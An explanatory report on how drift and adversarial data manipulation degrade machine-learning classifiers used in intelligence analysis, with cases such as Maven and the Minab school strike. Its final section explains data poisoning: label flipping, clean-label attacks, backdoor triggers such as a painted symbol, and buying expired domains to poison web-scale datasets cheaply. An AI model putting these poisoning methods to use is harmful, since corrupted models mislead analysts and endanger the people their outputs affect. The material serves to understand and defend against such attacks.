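# Concept drift and adversarial data manipulation in machine-learning intelligence analysis: threats and validation

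## What do classifiers do in intelligence analysis, and where can their data go wrong?

Intelligence services collect more imagery, signals, network traffic and text than their analysts can examine, so they use machine-learning models for a first sort. Most of these models are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or an intercepted message, to one of several categories. The term here includes detectors, which also locate objects in an image. A classifier learns to tell a tank from a lorry by training on examples rather than by following rules an engineer wrote, so its output stays reliable only if the examples were sound and the data it receives in use still resembles them.

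Both conditions can fail without anyone intending it. Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, written P(x, y). For example, images look different in a new season, and an army may buy more of one vehicle and fewer of another. Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in which label is correct for a given input. If a militia takes over a fleet of delivery vans, the correct label for images of those vans changes from civilian to military, even though the vans look the same. Many authors use "concept drift" for any kind of drift.

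Adversaries can also manipulate the data. In data poisoning, they insert or alter training data to change what a model learns. In evasion, they leave the trained model unchanged but alter its input, or the object that a sensor observes, so that the model misjudges it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone deliberately publishes for people, AI systems or both.

### What the models do

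Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort military AI by task. Vision models recognise weapons, soldiers and aircraft in sensor feeds. Other models search audio, thermal, seismic and radar data for patterns, and language-processing systems extract actors, locations and apparent intentions from social-media posts, emails and intercepted calls. Cyber units use classifiers to separate malicious software from harmless files. Large language models draft briefings and summaries. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expects AI co-workers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.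 A language model that writes summaries inherits classifiers' errors if it works from their output, though it is not a classifier in the ordinary sense.

The best-known system of this kind is Maven. The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in 2017, ostensibly to sort thousands of hours of drone footage with computer vision. Its leader, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, also meant from the outset to use it for targeting, according to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. The name now covers two connected things. NGA Maven is a set of vision models that find objects in images and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces US intelligence from maps and imagery, has run it since January 2023. The Maven Smart System is a software platform, built by Palantir, that combines such detections with other data and carries them through the steps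 of choosing and striking a target.

Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel accounts. It puts the ceiling of Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In November, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Coast Guard's plans now include the system too.

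Manson, in an interview with GZERO Media (2026), counted more than 179 data feeds in Maven and said that language models had raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. In Epic Fury, by the Pentagon's account, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, well below that capacity. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. This consolidation matters as much as volume, because one corrupted feed can now reach more people, who have fewer separate systems to check it against.

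### From satellite to finished report

Before a model can find aircraft in a satellite photograph of an airfield, it must be trained on labelled images. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, gives the order as data, labels, model, inference, detections. Annotators go through older images, draw a box around each aircraft and assign the box a category. This is slow and expensive. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page describes plans to buy more than $700 million of labelling, close to what the whole world had spent on it two years earlier.

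Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them afterwards as test data. They need these images to tell whether the model has learned what aircraft look like or has only memorised its training pictures. NGA maintains many models because, as Whitworth explained, developers can tailor them to different situations.

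Running the model on the new picture of the airfield, a step engineers call inference, produces a list of detections, each typically with a position, a category and a confidence score. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day. Analysts cannot open them all, so they use the detections to decide what to look at first. NGA's current director, Bredenkamp (2026), forecasts in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, a statement to a House subcommittee, that the agency's data intake will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

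What happens next depends on the user. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises. The software highlighted images for intelligence analysts and passed their findings to the officers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to analysts who examined the damage. In a slower setting, the analyst might confirm that two of the objects on the airfield are fighters, reject a third as a fuel truck, compare the result with intercepts and other sources that analysts have graded for reliability, and write the report.

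This human check, which is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, is sometimes cursory or absent. NGA circulates some products under a template stating that no human hands have touched them, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Manson told GZERO Media of an artillery targeter, at first a sceptic, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. For written output, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The targeter's story is one anecdote, and the article does not measure the effect it warns about.

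The airfield image, labeled with the analyst's judgment, may then become training data for the next version of the model. NGA's aims include converting analysts' structured observations into labels more effectively and getting more feedback from analysts to models. This cycle can be short. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER that lets users create a new model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. That speed helps when conditions change, but it leaves less time to inspect the new data.

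### Precision, recall and base rates

A false positive is an alert for something that is not there. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. The College of Policing's *Appendix 1* (2025), guidance for British police, recommends precision and recall for most AI tools that classify or predict. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when the target is rare. If one image in a thousand shows a missile launcher, a model that never raises an alert is 99.9 per cent accurate but finds no launchers.

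The base rate, meaning how common the target is, has a strong effect on precision. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the share of empty images that set off an alert. Then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

In an invented but reasonable case, a model with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent searches 100,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. It correctly flags 90 of these, but also flags 999 of the 99,900 empty images. Precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent, so the analyst dismisses about eleven false alarms for every launcher found. If the developers had tested the same model on a set in which half the images showed launchers, they would have correctly reported a precision of 99 per cent, but that figure would not describe the analyst's work.

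If the opponent withdraws half the launchers, precision falls to about 4 per cent, even though neither the model nor the launchers' appearance has changed. This is base-rate drift, a change in P(y). Developers can raise the score a detection needs to trigger an alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. The right threshold depends on whether a wasted hour or a missed launcher is worse, which can't be determined by statistics alone.

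### Four points where the data can fail

The training set can be out of date, or it can lack examples of the deserts, sensors or vehicle types that the model later encounters. Imagery companies, labelling contractors and partner services may all contribute to it, and someone with access to any of them could alter images or labels before training begins.

Live input changes with the world. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm's performance degrade as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because developers and users met in a regular 90-day cycle of building and testing. Adversaries can also alter live input to evade detection, for instance by parking a launcher under a net. Text gives them even more opportunity. According to Whitworth, one NGA tool for shipping safety gathers material from port websites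 and maritime periodicals. Anyone who can publish in such places can add text to a model's input.

When analysts' decisions are used as labels for retraining, the next model can learn their mistakes. If an analyst in a hurry accepts a plywood aircraft as real, the next model trains on a picture of plywood labelled "fighter". An opponent who fools both the model and the analyst has then poisoned the training data without breaking into any system. Feedback also consists mostly of objects the model flagged, because those are what analysts look at. The objects it missed are seldom labelled, so the model can keep missing similar ones through many rounds of retraining.

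The reference records used to check a model's output are the easiest data to overlook. To score a model, evaluators need ground truth, meaning correct labels established independently of the model. In practice they use test sets, databases of known equipment and assessments of battle damage, all of which contain errors and go out of date. A model that correctly finds a unit at its new base is marked wrong if the record still lists the old one. When the same annotators label both the training and test data, the model can learn their mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. Tampering with these records could also hide failures elsewhere in the process.

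### Why intelligence is a hard case

Users of many commercial models quickly learn whether a prediction was right, as when a shop sees whether a customer bought the product it recommended. In the launcher example, however, the 10 launchers the model missed are somewhere among the 98,911 images that raised no alert. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those images at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding even one. Estimating recall therefore requires either reviewing a very large number of images or learning from another source where the launchers were. That information may arrive months later or never, because the adversary is trying to conceal it.

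Secrecy keeps most outsiders from helping to check these systems. Probasco withholds details of the Maven Smart System because the military still uses it in operations, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discussing some military systems requires educated guesswork. NGA lists accuracy at or above human level among Maven's objectives but gives no figures. It has a programme to accredit models against its own criteria, and had accredited two by May 2025. Secrecy also slows repairs because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, an official told Harper, and secure computing power is scarce.

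In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) advise that evaluation continue after deployment as part of regular maintenance, because the world around the system keeps changing. In intelligence, part of that change comes from opponents responding to the system. An opponent who loses launchers at one kind of site will move them to another or build dummies. Makers of spam filters, fraud detectors and antivirus software face the same problem and can publish far more of their data, so their fields are useful stand-ins for intelligence analysis. The comparison is limited, however, because a security company can often run a suspicious file in isolation to see what it does, while an analyst with a photograph of a closed shed has no equivalent way to check what is inside.

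## How do changes in the operating environment make a classifier less accurate?

A classifier's accuracy depends on the data it is used on, so it can change when the data change, even if the model stays the same. If x is the input, such as an image, and y is its correct label, then P(x, y) is the probability that a particular input and label occur together, for example a grainy image of a long vehicle under trees and the label "launcher".

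There are two ways to factor this joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given image. P(y) is how common each category is, and P(x|y) is the range of appearances within a category. A change in any of these is drift, but the causes and repairs differ.

### New terrain, rarer targets and repurposed vans

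An army might train a vehicle detector in a desert and then use it in a forest, or replace the camera on its drones. What counts as a launcher stays the same, and so does P(y|x), but the distribution of input images, P(x), changes. This is called input drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained only on images of cars on sunny days and then used in snow. Other authors call input drift covariate shift, and some, including RAND's researchers, use the broader term "distributional shift".

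The loss of accuracy comes from an average. If e(x) is the chance that the model misjudges input x, its overall error rate is

error = Σ P(x) · e(x),

summed over all possible inputs. Input drift leaves every e(x) alone and moves weight towards inputs where e(x) is large. Take an invented detector that errs on 2 per cent of desert images and 30 per cent of forest images. On a test set that is nine-tenths desert, its error rate is 4.8 per cent. In a theatre that is four-fifths forest, it is 24.4 per cent. The detector is no worse in either terrain than it was before, and developers who had reported the two error rates separately could have predicted the result.

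The forest figure may be high because the training set held few forests, or because the model learned to rely partly on the background. Barboza and colleagues cite the well-known example of an image classifier that recognised cows partly by the green pasture around them and so could fail on cows on a beach. If all the tanks in a detector's training set stood on sand, the detector can likewise learn to treat sand as a cue for tanks. Testing it on more desert images won't expose the problem, because the cue works there.

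Base-rate drift is a change in how common the target is. If an opponent withdraws most of its launchers, for example, the model is still as likely to detect each one that remains, but an alert is more likely to be false.

In strict concept drift, a model keeps giving the old label after the correct one has changed. For example, it still labels delivery vans as civilian after a militia takes them over. Retraining with new labels only partly helps. If the militia has taken half the vans of a certain make, a classifier that uses only images can't tell which ones are military with more than 50% accuracy. Analysts would need another input, such as where each van parks at night.

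Barboza and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why this is hard to notice. They represent the world as a graph of causes and effects. If the label has no effect on anything the model observes, the rule that determines the label can change while P(x) stays exactly the same, so monitoring the inputs cannot reveal the change. This is the case as long as the militia doesn't modify its vans. If the label does affect what the model observes, P(x) may change too, as it does when fighters bolt gun mounts to the roofs.

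The three kinds are less separate than these examples suggest. Bayes' rule links them:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x).

If P(x|y) stays fixed and P(y) changes, P(y|x) has to change too. Suppose a certain blurred shape is twenty times as likely to appear in an image of a launcher as in an image of anything else. When launchers make up 5 per cent of the objects, the odds of a launcher are 1 to 19 before the shape is seen and 20 to 19 afterwards, which is a probability of 51 per cent. When launchers make up 0.5 per cent, the odds after the shape is seen are 20 to 199, or about 9 per cent, so the best label for the same shape changes from "launcher" to "something else".

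A change in proportions alone also counts as concept drift under the formula, even though the objects and their appearance stay the same. The separate name "base-rate drift" is still useful for these cases because they are easy to correct. Developers can multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, without retraining. But they need to know the new base rate, which an opponent has good reason to hide. Barboza and colleagues similarly point out that changes with different causes can look alike in P(x, y) and still need different repairs.

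### One model at two base rates

The precision formula given earlier shows how large the effect can be. Set recall, r, at 0.9 and the false-positive rate, f, at 0.01, and let the base rate, b, fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Out of every 10,000 images:

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 500 | 50 |
| Launchers found | 450 | 45 |
| Launchers missed | 50 | 5 |
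| False alarms | 95 | about 100 |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |

False alarms come from the empty images, which make up nearly the whole set in both columns, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. Correct alerts fall by nine-tenths. The share of alerts that correctly identify a launcher therefore drops from five in six to fewer than one in three, and an analyst may reasonably conclude that the software has broken. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so an evaluator who tracked only that figure would report an improvement in the same month that analysts stopped trusting the alerts.

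A rise in the base rate is more dangerous than a fall, because the alerts look more trustworthy while the model misses more launchers. If an opponent moves launchers into an area before an attack and the base rate climbs from 0.5 to 5 per cent, precision rises from 31 to 83 per cent, but the number of missed launchers rises from 5 to 50.

In principle, analysts can calculate the base rate from the number of alerts. If a is the share of images that raise an alert, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then the base rate is b = (a − f) / (r − f), and a fall from 545 alerts to 145 per 10,000 images implies the fall in the table. This works only if recall and the false-positive rate stay constant, because analysts cannot distinguish a few real launchers from a slightly worse model by the count alone. An area with no launchers would also produce 145 alerts if the false-positive rate had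 risen from 1 per cent to 1.45 per cent, perhaps because of a new kind of farm machinery.

### Sudden, slow and seasonal change

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) uses a common list of four patterns of concept drift over time: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring.

Sudden drift follows a discrete event, such as a new sensor, the outbreak of war or an order to repaint a fleet. Accuracy can fall enough for users to notice within days. No labelled examples of the new conditions exist on the day they begin, so the developers have little data for retraining.

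Slow drift can be gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, old and new exist side by side while the new takes over, as when an army replaces its lorries one battalion at a time. In incremental drift, a single thing changes in small steps, as when a lens slowly clouds. Both are hard for an analyst to detect because sampling noise hides each month's loss. Suppose accuracy starts at 90 per cent and falls by half a percentage point a month, and evaluators check 400 labelled images each month. The standard error of each monthly estimate is about 1.5 points, three times the monthly change. After a year the model has lost six points, though no month looked clearly worse than the one before. Evaluators are more likely to notice the decline if they recorded the starting accuracy and compare each month with it.

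Seasonal changes such as snow, leaf cover, harvests and monsoon cloud can make a classifier less accurate. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps probably encountered this seasonal drift when they saw an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted. A test in July doesn't measure how well a model will perform in January. If developers retrain the model each season on only the latest three months of data, it can lose in summer what it learned about winter, then fail again when the snow returns. To address this, developers can keep old winter images in the training set or keep a separate winter model.

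### Why the stated confidence can stay high

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. This score is an unreliable warning of drift because, given how it is calculated, it often does not fall when drift occurs.

A typical image classifier computes a raw score for each category, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 100 per cent. With scores of 5 for a launcher, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a bus, the confidence in "launcher" is 94 per cent. This calculation only compares the listed categories with one another. If the object is a farmer's water tank, a category the developers never included, the scores may still be 5, 2 and 1, and the classifier would then still report "launcher" with 94 per cent confidence.

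Unfamiliar inputs can raise a classifier's confidence. In the simplest models, each score is a weighted sum of measurements taken from the image, so doubling all the measurements doubles the scores. If the model is choosing between a launcher and a lorry, and the launcher scores 3 points higher, doubling widens the gap to 6 and raises the confidence in "launcher" from 95 to 99.8 per cent, even though a brighter image is no better evidence of a launcher. Deep neural networks are more complicated, but training fits them only to the examples provided and does little to limit their confidence on inputs unlike those.

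Developers can calibrate the scores so that answers with a confidence of 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time. But they have to do this on data they already hold, and the match lasts only while conditions resemble those in that data. With base-rate drift, the confidence still reflects the old base rate, so the blurred shape from the earlier example still gets 51 per cent when the true figure has dropped to 9 per cent. With strict concept drift, the confidence doesn't change at all, because the van's image is the same as last year's and the model therefore gives the same output.

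Confidence does fall on many unfamiliar images. It usually falls by less than accuracy does, which leaves a gap that users can't see.

### The Air Force target recogniser

The most quoted example of such a gap is a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson, whose remarks Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, blamed the people who had chosen the training data, not the algorithm.

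This case is an abrupt and rather extreme instance of input drift, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. No time had to pass, so the case does not prove that models decay with age, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Simpson's remarks do not establish how much each change contributed. They also omit how many images the testers used, how they counted a correct answer and how they arrived at the 90 per cent. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, writes that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test.

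The case does show that the mechanism in the previous section can have its full effect in a military program. It also points to the difficulty of collecting more data. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians from every angle, but an air force cannot photograph a Russian or Chinese missile battery whenever it likes. Militaries therefore tend to have many images from the angles used in past operations and very few from others. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones, but these may not match real images closely enough.

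### Maven's accuracy figures

Few figures on Maven's accuracy are public, and most come from one 2024 Bloomberg report. Livingstone, citing that report, writes that Pentagon data showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts, and that its success rate dropped in other terrain.

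The fall from 60 to below 30 per cent is the figure relevant to drift because it compares the same system in different conditions. It fits the account of input drift well, in which a system trained on too few images of cloud, murk and forest performs much worse when it encounters them. But bad weather also hides targets from human analysts, and there is no comparable figure for them. Some of the fall may come from images in which neither a person nor a machine could have found the target.

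The comparison of 60 with 84 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures a machine against people, not a machine before and after a change. The published accounts also do not define a correct identification, so the figures might mean recall, or accuracy on an undescribed mixture of objects, and the base-rate table shows how much that mixture can matter. The figures are more than two years old, and developers have had time to retrain or replace the models, so 60 per cent is a poor guide to the performance Maven's users saw in 2026.

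Maven's first algorithm was sent to the Middle East to examine video from small ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week after its trials began, it was recognising people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The gap between that figure and the later 60 per cent does not show that accuracy decayed over the years, because the algorithm, the sensor and the list of objects were all different.

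### What civilian data shows about the passage of time

Measuring the effect of time requires a fixed model and reliably dated data, which the public can find only in civilian work. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for changing conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained models to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, including "military facility" and "educational institution". The models were trained only on images from before 2013. They correctly classified about 60 per cent of other images from the same years and about 53 per cent of images from 2016 and 2017.

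The average loss of seven points over several years hides a much larger loss in one region. On the later images, the models did worst in Africa, where accuracy was only about 32 per cent, while in the earlier years even the weakest region had reached about 58 per cent. This matters because an analyst usually works on one region. New satellites also entered service in those years, so the passage of time may not explain the whole loss. A model for land use may also lose accuracy at quite a different rate from one for launchers, because features such as ports stay in place for decades.

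Malware detection is only a stand-in for intelligence work, but it gives finer measurements because security companies collect enormous numbers of dated files and eventually learn what most of them are. Kalný and colleagues used the Windows programs from the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, a public dataset. They discarded about a tenth of the samples because the dates looked unreliable. They divided the rest into two-month windows, trained a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about features of the file) on each window, and tested it on the next. Each tree had to tell one malware family from harmless software.

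Accuracy settled at around 98 per cent for four of the families, but for a fifth, wacatac, it dropped to 60 per cent in the middle of the year. All the trees had the same settings and schedule, so the difference lies in how the families, or at least their samples, changed. The researchers retrained the trees every two months, so the 98 per cent figures show how well a model works with fresh data, not how long one would stay accurate without retraining. The wacatac result shows that even two-month-old data can be too old.

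Kalný and colleagues also tried two-week windows. With these, changes in the trees' splitting rules predicted later losses of accuracy much less well, and the researchers concluded that drift in malware builds up gradually. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. A shorter window holds fewer files, so each measurement is noisier, and noise alone would weaken the link.

Their survey of earlier work suggests that classifiers do not lose accuracy at a standard rate. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) found no significant drift in the few malware families they covered. Chow and colleagues (2023), working on Android apps, traced the drift mainly to particular families of malware and hardly at all to harmless apps. Ceschin and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of updating the choice of features along with the model on two collections of Android apps, Drebin and AndroZoo.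 Compared with retraining the model alone, this improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 22 per cent on Drebin but by only 9 per cent on AndroZoo. Since the benefit of one remedy differs this much between two sets of phone apps, the time a malware classifier stays accurate cannot be assumed to apply to a classifier that identifies tanks.

The method carries over better. Time-ordered tests such as TESSERACT train on older files and test on newer ones, because a random split puts later files in the training data and hides the decay. The causes carry over too. Kalný and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues distinguished three reasons malware changes: its makers fix faults and add functions, compilers and software libraries change, and makers disguise it to escape detection. Only the disguise is aimed at the detector. Armies also buy new radios and rebuild their garages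 for reasons unrelated to any classifier, and this changes the images.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, while Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The public evidence points to an outdated entry in a target database, which had once been accurate, rather than to the AI error that many people assumed.

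The school building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. It had been inside the same perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible from 2017. The change was therefore visible in satellite images for about nine years before the strike.

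At least one American analyst flagged the changes to the building in 2019, but did so in a digital tool with no link to the database from which the military develops its targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Military staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

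Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Cohen also reports that a standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the separate Pentagon inquiry was meant to replace it.

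Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials also blamed people, specifically those maintaining the target lists. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Erfan (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent records. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying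 data or for finding deficiencies in it.

These accounts can all be true. People can rely too heavily on software that has made no recognition error, by assuming it performs a check nobody set it up to perform.

Whether the case counts as drift depends on what one takes as the input. A target database is like a lookup table that takes coordinates and returns a category. The correct category for these coordinates changed but the entry did not, which has the form of strict concept drift. A vision model's input is the picture, which did change. A model with a recent image might well have labelled the building correctly, but evaluators who scored it against the database would then have marked it wrong.

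No public evidence shows that a vision model examined the site. Albergotti's sources could not say whether anyone had requested a computer comparison of old and new images, which is common practice when a reviewer notices something odd. It is also unclear whether Central Command ran the optional vetting process that checks the intelligence behind a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The list of causes therefore relies on what officials told reporters. Erfan says that since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

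## How does poisoned training data change what a model learns?

Data poisoning changes the model itself, unlike concept drift, in which the model stays the same while the world changes. Training software cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones, so anyone who can add or alter training examples can influence what the model learns.

### Wrong labels, right labels and hidden triggers

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes an image's label without altering the image. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) imagines a drone-image classifier whose training set labels pictures of enemy vehicles "civilian trucks", so that the model later under-reports threats. The attacker needs write access to the labels, and could get it through a dishonest annotator, a labelling contractor or a break-in.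 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that making a model worse at everything may take a large percentage of false labels, while several can be enough to change its answer for one chosen target.

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker who can't change the labels supplies examples that an honest annotator will label correctly. Security companies, for instance, collect suspicious files through platforms that accept outside submissions, and antivirus tools then label them, so an attacker controls the file but not its label. Correctly labeled examples can still mislead a model. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam emails containing many words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages.

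An army could in principle poison an opponent's training data without access to any computer. If it parked every launcher beside a water tower while the opponent was collecting training images, the opponent's model might learn to look for water towers, and the army could then move the launchers away from them. Subtler clean-label attacks change pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These attacks often require detailed knowledge of the target model, or a substitute similar enough that an attack built on the substitute also works on the target.

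In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to link a chosen trigger with a wrong answer. Hershkovitz describes a hypothetical satellite-imagery tool that classifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as "friendly". The tool works normally on ships without the symbol, so testers who don't know the trigger measure ordinary accuracy. The attacker usually needs access first to the training data and later to whatever the model observes, in order to place the trigger there.

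Poisoning that damages a whole model is the easiest kind to notice because, as NIST points out, it lowers standard measures such as precision and recall. Narrower attacks may hardly affect these measures. Hershkovitz describes a model for detecting online radicalisation that works for most people but wrongly marks posts from one minority as high-risk. Its average accuracy would look fine, much as the satellite-image benchmark's average hid poor results in Africa.

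### Ten false examples

Suppose a classifier gives each network connection a single score. It has learned from 100 benign examples with a mean score of 2 and 100 hostile ones with a mean of 6, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It sets its threshold midway between the two means, at 4, and labels everything above that hostile. It therefore misses the roughly 2.3 per cent of hostile connections that score below 4.

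An attacker now adds n false examples, all with score p and all labelled "benign". The benign mean rises by

n · (p − 2) / (100 + n),

and the threshold rises by half as much. Ten examples at 12 raise the mean by 0.91 and the threshold by about 0.45. The table compares this with two other attacks, each using ten examples.

| Added examples | Threshold | Hostile cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
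| None | 4.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Ten at 12, labelled benign | 4.45 | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Ten at 6, labelled benign | 4.18 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Ten at 12, labelled hostile | 4.27 | 4.2% | 1.2% |

The poisoned examples that score 12 do the most damage and are the easiest to find. They are labelled benign but score twice as high as the average hostile connection, so anyone who plots the data will see them. The poisoned examples that score 6 fall among the real hostile ones, so they don't stand out in a plot that ignores labels. They have the same effect on the threshold as flipping the labels of ten typical hostile examples.

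A reviewer who examines the "benign" group separately is more likely to find the false examples, but those examples raise the group's mean and widen its spread, which makes each one look less unusual. The examples at 6 are only 2.4 standard deviations from the poisoned group's mean, so a reviewer who discards only points more than three standard deviations out would keep all ten. The same rule would narrowly exclude the examples at 12.

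An attacker could hide the poisoned examples even better by giving them a score of 3, which is quite normal for benign connections. But matching the effect of ten examples with a score of 12 would then take 1,000 examples, ten times the number of genuine benign ones, and someone might well ask where they came from. The attacker has to accept less damage or less concealment, or find a way to insert far more data.

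The last row of the table shows a clean-label attack. The ten added connections are extreme but hostile, and the annotator labels them correctly. They raise the hostile mean, so the classifier misses more of the ordinary hostile connections.

All three attacks also reduce false alarms, which can make the poisoned classifier look better. If one connection in 100 is hostile, the examples at 12 raise overall accuracy from 97.7 to 99.2 per cent, but the classifier misses nearly three times as many hostile connections.

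Few modern classifiers are this simple, though the published targets NIST lists include anomaly detectors that compare new data with an average. In a model that averages, adding benign data reduces the effect of the poisoned examples. With 10,000 benign examples instead of 100, the ten poisoned examples at 12 would move the threshold by only 0.005.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

These attacks work only if the false examples reach the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could place them in the enormous public datasets used to train many image and language models.

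The first, split-view poisoning, exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. Because of size, privacy and copyright, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains expire after the maintainers compile the list, and whoever buys an expired domain decides which pictures its addresses return to users who download later.

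At July 2023 prices, a buyer could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.1 per cent of COYO-700M and 0.6 per cent of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. Older collections are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but fewer people download some of them.

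Poisoning even a tiny share of the training data can change what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a picture they had chosen 60 per cent of the time. They also bought several expired domains from each dataset they studied and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they sent back only error messages.

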